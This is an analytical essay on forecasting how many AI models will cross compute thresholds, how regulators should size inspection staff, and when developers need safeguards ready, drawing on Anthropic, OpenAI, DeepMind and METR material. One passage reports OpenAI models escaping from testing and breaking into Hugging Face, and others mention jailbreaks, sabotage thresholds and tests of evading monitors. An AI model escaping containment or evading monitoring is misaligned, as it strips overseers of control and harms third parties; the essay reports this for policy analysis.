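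Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the cost of the largest training run, the number of notable models a year and the number that come close to the largest, and combines these projections into three scenarios. By the start of 2027 there are about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP in the conservative scenario, 30 in the median one and 80 in the aggressive one. By 2030 the figures are 61, 235 and 528. Investment in the largest cluster of chips levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

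Kumar and Manning forecast 12, 24 and 38 for the same date. The central figures are close, partly because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database. The upper figures differ by a factor of two, and they matter most to a regulator that fears being short of staff.

In a stricter test, Epoch AI fitted the method to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would exceed each of four compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models. When it started from 2019 data, they were off by 8.5.

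The scenarios are harder to plan with because nobody has said how likely they are. Suppose a planner gives the conservative and aggressive scenarios a 25% chance each and the median one 50%. By the critical ratio, she should then plan for 30 models if a shortfall is less than three times as bad as idle capacity, and for 80 if it is more. Near that threshold, a tiny change in how bad she thinks a shortfall is would nearly triple her staff. She should spread the probability over the numbers in between before using the scenarios for decisions like this.

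### Staffing for 165 models

Suppose an agency has to supervise every model above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, and its capacity is the number of models it can supervise. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 such models, with a 5th percentile of 103 and a 95th percentile of 306. A lognormal distribution matched to their median and 95th percentile has a log standard deviation of ln(306/165)/1.645, or about 0.375. Its 5th percentile is 89, so it is a little too wide at the low end. This fit and the cost ratios below are illustrative.

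An agency that hires for 165 models and budgets as if there will be 165 expects to leave none unsupervised. On average it will leave 32. For a lognormal with median m and log-spread s, the average excess over the median is

m × [exp(s²/2) × Φ(s) − ½],

where Φ(s) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below s. Here that is 165 × (1.073 × 0.646 − 0.5), or 32. Half of the time there is no excess at all, and in the other half it averages 64 models.

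The table compares three capacities. Each unit of idle capacity costs one point, and each unsupervised model costs one, four or nine.

| Capacity | Average models unsupervised | Average idle capacity | Cost if a shortfall is equally bad | Four times as bad | Nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 (median) | 32 | 20 | 52 | 148 | 307 |
| 226 (80th percentile) | 11 | 61 | 72 | 107 | 164 |
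| 267 (90th percentile) | 6 | 96 | 101 | 118 | 146 |

If a shortfall is four times as bad as idle capacity, the agency should plan for about 226 models, and if it is nine times as bad, for about 267. If the two are equally bad, the agency should plan for the median, and planning for 267 would nearly double the combined loss from shortfalls and idle capacity. Officials who can't agree on the ratio might settle on 226, because its loss is at most 40% higher than the best plan's in any column. The median and 267 each have about twice the best plan's loss in one column.

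If leaving inspectors idle were three times as bad as leaving models unsupervised, perhaps because the inspectors would otherwise be working on something urgent, the best capacity would be about 128.

If each inspector covered four models, an arbitrary figure used to give a sense of scale, 165 models would need about 41 inspectors, 226 about 57 and 267 about 67. The AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office has about 40 people, which is roughly enough for the median of 165 models if nobody in the unit does anything else.

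The agency also has to decide whether to staff for the total number of models or only for new ones. If most of the work comes when a company releases a model, it should staff for new models. The median total rises by 48 in 2028, from 117 to 165, so the release work would cover less than a third of the total. If the duties last as long as the model is on the market, as incident reporting does, the total matters more.

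Hiring later would reduce the margin. Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast for the end of that year has a log-spread of only about 0.21, which puts the 90th percentile about 31% above the median, compared with 62% for 2028. An agency that can recruit and train people within months can therefore wait for better forecasts and carry half the spare capacity of an agency that needs two years and has to hire now.

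### Doubt about the model widens the tail

The staffing table uses only Kumar and Manning's main forecast, but their version with more small models gives a median of 359. If the planner gives the main forecast an 80% chance of being nearer the truth and the other version 20%, and fits a lognormal to each, the pooled median is about 185, only 12% higher than the main forecast's. The 80th percentile rises from 226 to about 290, and the 90th from 267 to about 377.

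A planner who used the median would hardly notice the change and could reasonably decide that the argument about small models didn't matter. For someone planning at nine to one, the change adds 110 models, more than the gap between the original median and 90th percentile.

Kumar and Manning also warn that their counts aren't the EU's caseload, which could be smaller. The Act doesn't cover models released only in other markets, such as China, and it may not cover image and video generators or models that were on sale before the rules began. Companies might also avoid Europe because of the rules. But the caseload could be larger if the EU regulates firms that substantially modify someone else's model, which the forecast leaves out. A planner could add each of these to the simulation as an uncertain input.

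### Thresholds that move with the largest model

A fixed threshold catches more models every year because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning also forecast a "frontier-connected" threshold, which a regulator sets relative to the largest model so far. For example, the regulator could apply its rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute, and update that figure every three months.

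The median number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The lowest 5th percentile in those years is 6 and the highest 95th percentile is 35.

The arithmetic of the single run shows why the median stays flat. Let C be the total training compute and s the largest model's share of it. The top band has 0.9C to spend, and a typical model in it uses about 0.316 × sC, because the geometric mean of a tenth and one is 0.316. The number of models is therefore about

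0.9C / (0.316 × sC) = 2.85/s.

C cancels, so the count depends on how concentrated the industry is, not on growth in total compute. The band contains about 57 models if the largest model takes 5% of the compute, 14 if it takes 20%, and six if it takes half.

Even when the median is steady, planning for it isn't safe. A lognormal with a median of 15 and a 95th percentile of 35 has a log-spread of about 0.52, wider than the 0.375 for the fixed threshold. At nine to one, the agency should plan for about 29 models a year, almost double the median. That is only 14 extra models, and the margin doesn't have to grow every year. Kumar and Manning's check on past years also suggests keeping a margin. The median for this band was 9 for both 2021 and 2022, but the actual counts were 19 and 16.

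A relative threshold requires the regulator to know how much compute the largest model used, and companies rarely publish that. It also lets one company raise the threshold for everyone. If the largest model uses 10^27 FLOP, the rules cover models above 10^26. If somebody then trains one with 10^28, a new model with 5 × 10^26 falls outside the rules, although it is no less dangerous than it would have been a month earlier. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier. Absolute ability seems more important for a model that could help someone build a weapon, while it is reasonable to look at the frontier for risks from abilities nobody has studied yet.

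### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold has a second weakness, and raising the threshold makes it worse. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so models below the threshold will eventually be able to do what once took a model above it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/g² FLOP in two years.

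Epoch AI's threshold report cites estimates of g from 1.8 to 5.3, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts g at about six. Epoch AI makes such estimates by measuring how fast the abilities of leading models have grown and attributing to better software the part that growth in training compute doesn't explain.

| Yearly gain (g) | Compute for the same ability after two years | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
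|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| 5.3 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 |

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models above it have a worrying ability. Her central estimate is that the compute needed for that ability falls threefold each year. She might schedule a review in two years, when the ability would still need slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year instead, the ability will need only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP by then, and models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will have had it for about eight months.

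The table probably overstates the erosion for small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If a sixfold gain at the frontier were only fourfold for the smaller runs that matter here, training a model with the ability would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, roughly twice the figure in the table.

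A fixed compute threshold can be too strict and too loose at once, because it covers many models that are now ordinary and misses smaller ones that have caught up with an earlier frontier. Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would cut the median forecast for 2028 from 165 covered models to 81, but it would also exempt every model that had reached the old frontier with less compute. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, which supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute should only be a first filter. Regulators would need another criterion, such as a test for dangerous abilities, to cover a small model that worries them.

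### The forecasts against late 2026

A mid-2025 list by Epoch AI has 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might be. Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64, so the early evidence fits that range. The list has only two models above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch AI labels speculative. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 7 such models, with a 5th percentile of 3.

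Counting models this way depends on outsiders' estimates of compute. Epoch AI has high-precision figures for only nine of its 33 models. For many of the rest, it infers compute from test scores. When it tried that method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

In December 2026 a developer said that such estimates had mostly been too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is the company's chief science officer and can see the real numbers, so this is much better evidence than a guess from test scores. But it covers only one company, and "most" allows for exceptions. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the news bad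 for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply, thought that the largest Claude models had probably used more than 10^26.

Suppose outsiders overestimated every model's compute by a factor of two. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 has about 22 models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If those are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about seven would really be below 10^26, and the median number of models above that threshold would fall from 24 to about 17. The drop would be larger if the models bunch towards the lower end, as they probably do. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same error would remove about 16 of 77 models. Claude models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would still count in Europe.

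The rules have also changed. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP was meant partly for the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which used that figure to decide which models needed export controls. In May 2025, weeks after the forecast came out, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. An agency that had begun hiring for the median forecast of 81 models by 2028 would have prepared for a rule that never took effect, and hiring for the 90th percentile would have wasted more. Neither forecast gives a probability that the rule would be rescinded.

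State law still uses the same figure. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a Claude model that advanced the frontier with less than that would fall outside the definition. The work each covered model brings may also grow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply when OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. A California planner should therefore treat the hours per model as uncertain too, with some chance of a large increase.

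Europe's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can raise or lower it. The AI safety unit has roughly one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. If the number of models reaches the 95th percentile of the forecast for 2028, each person on the same staff would have between seven and eight models.

### Choosing a different thing to measure

Kaplan's article was a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limits based on pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss generally means a more capable model.

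Kaplan's objection also applies to compute thresholds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Most of the difference came from later training, which the loss doesn't measure. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

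Total compute includes later training if companies count it, but it doesn't show how well they used that compute. Kaplan would use three measures together: an index of abilities, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures. These measures would track danger more closely than compute does, but they are harder to forecast. A company can estimate a model's compute before training starts, but nobody can measure its index score until the model exists. A regulator who adopted these measures would probably have a wider range for the number of models she must supervise, and would need a larger margin of staff for the same cost ratio.

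### Plans that can be too small or too large

Hiring for the median forecast of models above 10^25 FLOP could easily leave the EU with too few people, because the distribution has a long upper tail, the data leave out small models, and untrained inspectors can't fill a gap quickly. The case for planning above the median is weaker if the Commission can raise the threshold at short notice. In a year with 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, about 148 might be above 10^26, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models to oversee and make a staff shortage less harmful. But it would also end oversight of some models that may have become dangerous through better algorithms. The Commission should include that risk when it estimates the harm from a shortage, before it relies on raising the threshold.

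The median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP may already have been too high. If the true number for the end of 2026 is about 17, an agency that hired for the median of 24 has enough staff for seven more models than it needs to cover. One that hired for the 90th percentile, about 34, has twice the staff it needs. Using the whole range in 2025 would still have been reasonable given the forecast, since 17 is well inside its interval of 12 to 38. The extra staff would have protected against a higher count, though they weren't needed that year.

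Whether spare capacity is worthwhile depends on what else the agency's staff can do. Inspectors who can evaluate models can also investigate incidents, check companies' safety frameworks or help develop the tests that a compute threshold can't replace. If that work is worth half as much as supervising models, the loss from idle capacity falls by half, and a shortfall becomes eight times as bad as an equal amount of idle capacity, instead of four times. The best capacity for 2028 then rises from 226 models to about 260. An agency whose specialists can do nothing else should plan closer to the median.

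## Having safeguards ready before a dangerous capability arrives

An agency that hires too few inspectors can usually hire more the following year. A developer whose safeguard is late has a harder problem, because the dangerous model already exists. The developer must either hold the model back until the safeguard works or let people use it without one. If it plans to have the safeguard ready on the median arrival date, there is a 50% chance that the capability arrives first and it faces that choice.

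### A year to spare

Companies are also unsure how long their safeguards will take. Suppose a company wants to protect a model against theft, which means designing the protections, building them, and testing them against skilled attackers. Each of these three stages has a median of 12 months and a log-spread of 0.8, so the company is 90% sure that each will take between 3 and 45 months. The capability that would make the model worth stealing has a median arrival time of 48 months from now, with the same log-spread. A manager who adds up the three medians gets 36 months and reports that the project has a year to spare.

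Adding the stages' medians underestimates the median total, because a stage can overrun by years but can't finish more than 12 months early. If the stages are independent, the median total is about 43 months, which leaves five months before the capability's median arrival. Comparing the two medians also ignores the range around each of them. The chance that the safeguard takes longer than the capability is about 46%, only slightly lower than it would be with no slack.

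If the three stages always run fast or slow together, the median total really is 36 months, and the chance of being late takes only a few steps to work out. The total is 36 × exp(0.8Z₁) and the arrival time is 48 × exp(0.8Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard bell-curve variables. The safeguard is late when the total exceeds the arrival time, which happens when

0.8 × (Z₁ − Z₂) > ln(48/36) = 0.288.

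The left side has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13. The year of slack equals only a quarter of a standard deviation, so the chance of being late is 40%.

| How the stages run | Median total | Chance of being late | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes exactly 12 months | 36 months | 36% | 5 months |
| One after another, independent | 43 months | 46% | 14 months |
| One after another, fast or slow together | 36 months | 40% | 17 months |
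| All at once, independent | 23 months | 24% | 5 months |

The last column gives the average delay between the capability's arrival and the safeguard's completion, counted as zero whenever the safeguard is ready first. When the three stages tend to run long or short together, the company is late less often but by more, because a long stage usually comes with two other long ones. The manager reported having a year to spare, but should have reported an average delay of more than a year.

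The first row shows that better project management can't remove most of the risk. Even if every stage takes exactly as long as planned, the capability has a 36% chance of arriving within 36 months. Running the stages at the same time reduces the risk much more, but few companies can test a protection before they have designed it. Starting earlier reduces the risk only gradually. To lower the chance of being late to 10%, the company with independent stages would have to start when the median arrival was about twelve years away.

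These figures assume that the speed of AI progress has no effect on the speed of the safeguard work. If AI tools help with both, the safeguard will tend to be further along when a capability arrives early. In the third row, a correlation of 0.5 between the two speeds (on the logarithmic scale) lowers the chance that the safeguard is late only from 40% to 36%, and the gain is probably smaller for work that depends on construction or recruitment.

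### How long real safeguards have taken

Developers rarely publish both when they started work on a safeguard and when it worked. One exception is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former safety goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would finish by 1 January 2027, ten and a half months later. It finished on 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months.

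That is encouraging, but it is a single case from a biased sample. Anthropic archives a goal when it completes or substantially changes it, so goals that finish early appear in the archive before those that overrun. The goal in this case also covered only a method for testing classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, here involving chemical and biological weapons.

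Less than two months later, the same company announced that another safeguard was late. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic postponed the release of its newest model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for a model that capable. It also limited its own staff's use of the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied by January. The six weeks are therefore also a forecast, and they leave out any time spent on the safeguard before the model was finished.

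It is harder to predict when a model's weights will be well protected. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, the fourth of RAND's five security levels, before AI can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic itself plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. The policy sets no completion date for them, and a median forecast is unreliable for a research project that may fail.

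When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said that some of the later safeguards, such as robust protection against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. If a planner assumes a 20% chance that the security work never succeeds, and the stages are otherwise independent as before, the chance of being late is 0.2 + 0.8 × 46%, or 57%. Anthropic has also warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

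### Safeguards that a developer can apply at any time

One way to have safeguards ready in time is to prefer those with short lead times. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make Google DeepMind's case for this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible that it will be by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, in which the company can put its safeguards in place quickly if it suddenly needs them. In practice, this means concentrating on methods that fit the way developers already train and run models, such as monitoring, access restrictions, and better human supervision of training.

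The argument holds whatever the median date, provided an early arrival is likely enough to matter and a safeguard can be built quickly enough to cope with it. Suppose the company in the example could build a cruder protection with a median build time of six months and the same log-spread. It would have a 3% chance of being late, compared with 46% for the thorough one. If the same staff build both and start with the crude version, the thorough version's chance of being late rises to about 53%. Accepting that delay seems worthwhile if the crude protection stops most thieves, but not if it stops only amateurs.

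Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they pass over some approaches that could offer more general theoretical guarantees, because nobody knows whether those approaches will be ready in time. A company that expected thirty more years of warning would divide its research differently. Their approach also assumes what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general ability won't make large jumps while compute and research effort grow gradually. They don't assume that progress will be steady over calendar time, since AI that automates research could squeeze several years of progress into one. A developer can then plan for the next few increases in scale and postpone the rest, but it has to set its schedule by those increases rather than by the calendar.

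### The first of several developers

A company worried about theft of its model needs to forecast when that model will have a dangerous capability, while a government worried about the capability existing anywhere needs to forecast when the first company will reach it, which can be years earlier.

Suppose five developers each have a median arrival 48 months away, and their dates are independent. The chance that all five take longer than the median is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or 3%, so the chance that at least one has arrived by then is 97%. The median date of the first arrival is the point at which the chance that nobody has arrived falls to 50%. If p is each developer's chance of having arrived, then

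(1 − p)⁵ = 0.5, so p = 0.13.

The median time until the first developer reaches the capability is therefore the 13th percentile of each developer's own forecast. With the log-spread of 0.8, that is 19 months.

Real developers aren't independent, because they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If one is slow, the others probably are too. The table shows how the result changes as the correlation between their arrival times (again on the logarithmic scale) rises.

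| Correlation | Chance that someone arrives within 48 months | Median first arrival | Percentile of each developer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 19 months | 13th |
| 0.5 | 83% | 25 months | 21st |
| 0.8 | 71% | 32 months | 30th |
| 1 | 50% | 48 months | 50th |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, a government that prepares for the shared median has a 71% chance of being late. Before correcting for this, a planner should check what the forecasters were asked. Many published dates, including the AI Futures Project's dates for an automated coder, already refer to the leading company, so correcting them would count the same effect twice.

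The same arithmetic applies when one developer tracks several dangerous capabilities. If capabilities in biology, hacking and AI research each have a median arrival of 48 months and are independent, the chance that at least one arrives by then is 87.5%, and the median first arrival is 25 months away. This matters most for safeguards that serve all three, such as security for the model weights, because the developer needs them when the first capability arrives. Each area also needs a stricter target, because a 10% chance of being late in each gives a 27% chance of being late in at least one. To keep the overall chance at 10%, the developer would need to keep each below about 3.5%.

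Forecasting errors are also likely to be correlated across areas. The experts expected AI to match top virologists on a laboratory test only after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025. They might well have expected dangerous hacking capabilities too late as well. The more closely the arrival dates move together, the more likely the company is to be either in time for all three areas or late for most of them.

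### Margins between evaluations

Models improve between tests, so a company that wants to avoid crossing a capability threshold unnoticed has to act while its model is still below the threshold. Suppose that a dangerous ability, measured on some agreed scale, doubles every d months and that the company tests for it every t months. The ability can grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) before the next test, so the company has to act once a test shows the ability is within that factor of the threshold.

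| Time between tests | Margin if the ability doubles every 4 months | Margin if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 (0.75 doublings) | 2.8 (1.5 doublings) |
| 6 months | 2.8 (1.5 doublings) | 8 (3 doublings) |

If the median doubling time is four months, a company that tests quarterly with a margin of 1.7 is planning around the median. A model that starts at the edge of that margin has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold before the next test. If there is a 10% chance that the doubling time is two months or less, a company that wants to keep that risk to 10% needs to use the right-hand column.

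The margin must also cover the time it takes to build the safeguard, unless the safeguard already exists. Anthropic needed seven and a half months for its jailbreak-finding method. Over that period plus three months between tests, the ability would grow sixfold if it doubled every four months, and 38-fold if it doubled every two. A company that adopted the larger margin would start building the safeguard when a model had a thirty-eighth of the dangerous ability. If the ability then doubled only every eight months, the safeguard would go unused for more than two and a half years. Shortening the time needed to build safeguards is therefore better than widening the margin.

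Anthropic's safety policy used to include a sixfold buffer and require a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or three months of other improvements. In October 2024 the company lengthened the three months to six and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further development would affect its models. Anthropic explains in the policy's change log that quarterly assessments had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the science wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer confidently.

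Both reasons are fair, but uncertainty about the right margin is a reason to make it larger rather than leave out the number. On the same invented scale, a sixfold buffer covers 2.6 doublings, which is more than ten months of growth at the median rate and about five months at the fast rate. That would have been enough for the old interval at either rate, but too little for the new interval at the fast rate.

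The policy in force since July 2026 relies less on the calendar. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and also has to publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than the ones it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis. Testing each new model limits unnoticed growth in capability to the jump from one model to the next. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones, which would leave some time for testing before a flaw could spread.

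### Present ability and expected ability

The four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy differ in whether they apply to what a model can already do or to what the company thinks its models will do.

| Threshold | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| New chemical or biological weapons | AI can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need |
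| Sabotage by the AI itself | It is plausible that widely trusted AI systems could cause lasting damage that raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| Automated research | AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation |

The two weapons thresholds depend on present ability. The sabotage threshold requires only plausibility, a much lower bar than 50%. Only the research threshold mentions expectation.

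Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards against misuse if it finds them. It can also prepare those safeguards ahead of time, using forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold. Using tests to add safeguards and forecasts to prepare them is sensible, because a false alarm that triggers preparation costs money, while one that triggers release restrictions also hurts users. But Shah and colleagues don't specify which percentile of the forecast to prepare for, and a team that used the median would be late half the time.

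The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties safeguards to a model's assessed capabilities. Safeguards must be in place before release for capabilities rated "High", and during development as well for those rated "Critical".

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted safeguards before they were sure that a model needed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the biological weapons threshold. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The cost-loss rule recommends acting under such uncertainty when the burden of a precaution is small compared with the harm. Anthropic could act at once because it had built its classifiers beforehand.

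### A speed-up of 1.97

The research threshold became a live question in the second half of 2026, and the dispute turned on a single central estimate.

Anthropic's policy defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, baseline progress is a ninefold gain a year, and a doubled rate is an 81-fold gain, not 18-fold. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The threshold applies only if continuing the trend also seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

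In its public risk report for August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. The evaluator METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

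If the uncertainty around 1.97 has a log-spread of 0.2, there is a 47% chance that the true factor exceeds two. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, though nowhere near to zero. A planner who checks only whether the central estimate has passed the threshold would treat 1.97 the same as 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed it.

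METR also made its own measurement, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

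The main evidence for the speed-up was Anthropic's index of abilities, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate the gain on messier work.

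Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

The estimate shows how much a change of pace can affect a safeguard plan. Suppose the company in the first example based its 48-month forecast on the old pace continuing, and that its stages are independent and gain nothing from the speed-up.

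| Speed-up | Median arrival | Chance that the safeguard is late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 months | 46% |
| 1.3 times | 37 months | 57% |
| 2 times | 24 months | 73% |
| 3 times | 16 months | 85% |

If AI also doubled the speed of the safeguard work, the chance would return to 46%. A forecast that already allowed for faster progress would need a smaller correction, or none.

Five days after METR's reports appeared, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Zinner, the company said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A document about its newest model, published a day earlier, stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the trend.

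The filing also contains the best argument for acting on expectations. Much of the evidence about acceleration, such as test scores, comes late because it reflects research that has already happened. Anthropic first warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened to it. Earlier evidence had also been weak. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey on AI use was little help in judging the overall level of risk, partly because people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

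The meaning of "expect" is still unclear. If it means "more likely than not", the company acts only when its median forecast passes two, and the threshold is a median plan that looks further ahead. If it means "likely enough to justify the precautions", the threshold could apply at a probability of 20% or lower. The filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on METR's assessment and the policy's wording, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

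Meeting it also placed relatively light demands on Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals on its public roadmap. Those include the security projects, logs of all critical AI development that AI systems then search for threats, and tests of its models' behaviour. None of this requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, so a false alarm would cause it little disruption.

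### Why developers don't act earlier

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026, and the first reason it gives is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

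It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition will probably seldom be met. If each of four rivals has an independent 50% chance of catching up within a year, there is a 6% chance that none of them will. Anthropic also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and its release delay in November shows that it will sometimes hold a model back.

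Competition is a good argument against a company holding back a finished model when its rivals don't. It is a much weaker argument against building a safeguard early, which takes money and staff but doesn't stop the company from training its next model. Early work also shortens a later pause. In the first example, the average delay falls from 14 months to 5 if the stages can run at the same time. A company worried about losing ground to rivals therefore has a commercial reason to prepare early.

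Developers also fear building the wrong safeguards. Anthropic's early policy treated an AI's ability to copy itself and survive without help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level of this ability it had first considered didn't need them. It would have spent the effort too soon if it had built them on the original schedule. It has since stopped listing specific controls for future levels of ability because it found such lists too rigid. Shah and colleagues similarly postpone work on risks whose path they can't yet foresee, though they accept that developers have to prepare for severe harms before the evidence is clear.

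Delay can also harm the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring large gains in medicine and science. But he also wants the industry to slow down, and his objection to a general halt is no reason to put off building classifiers or securing the model's weights until the model is finished.

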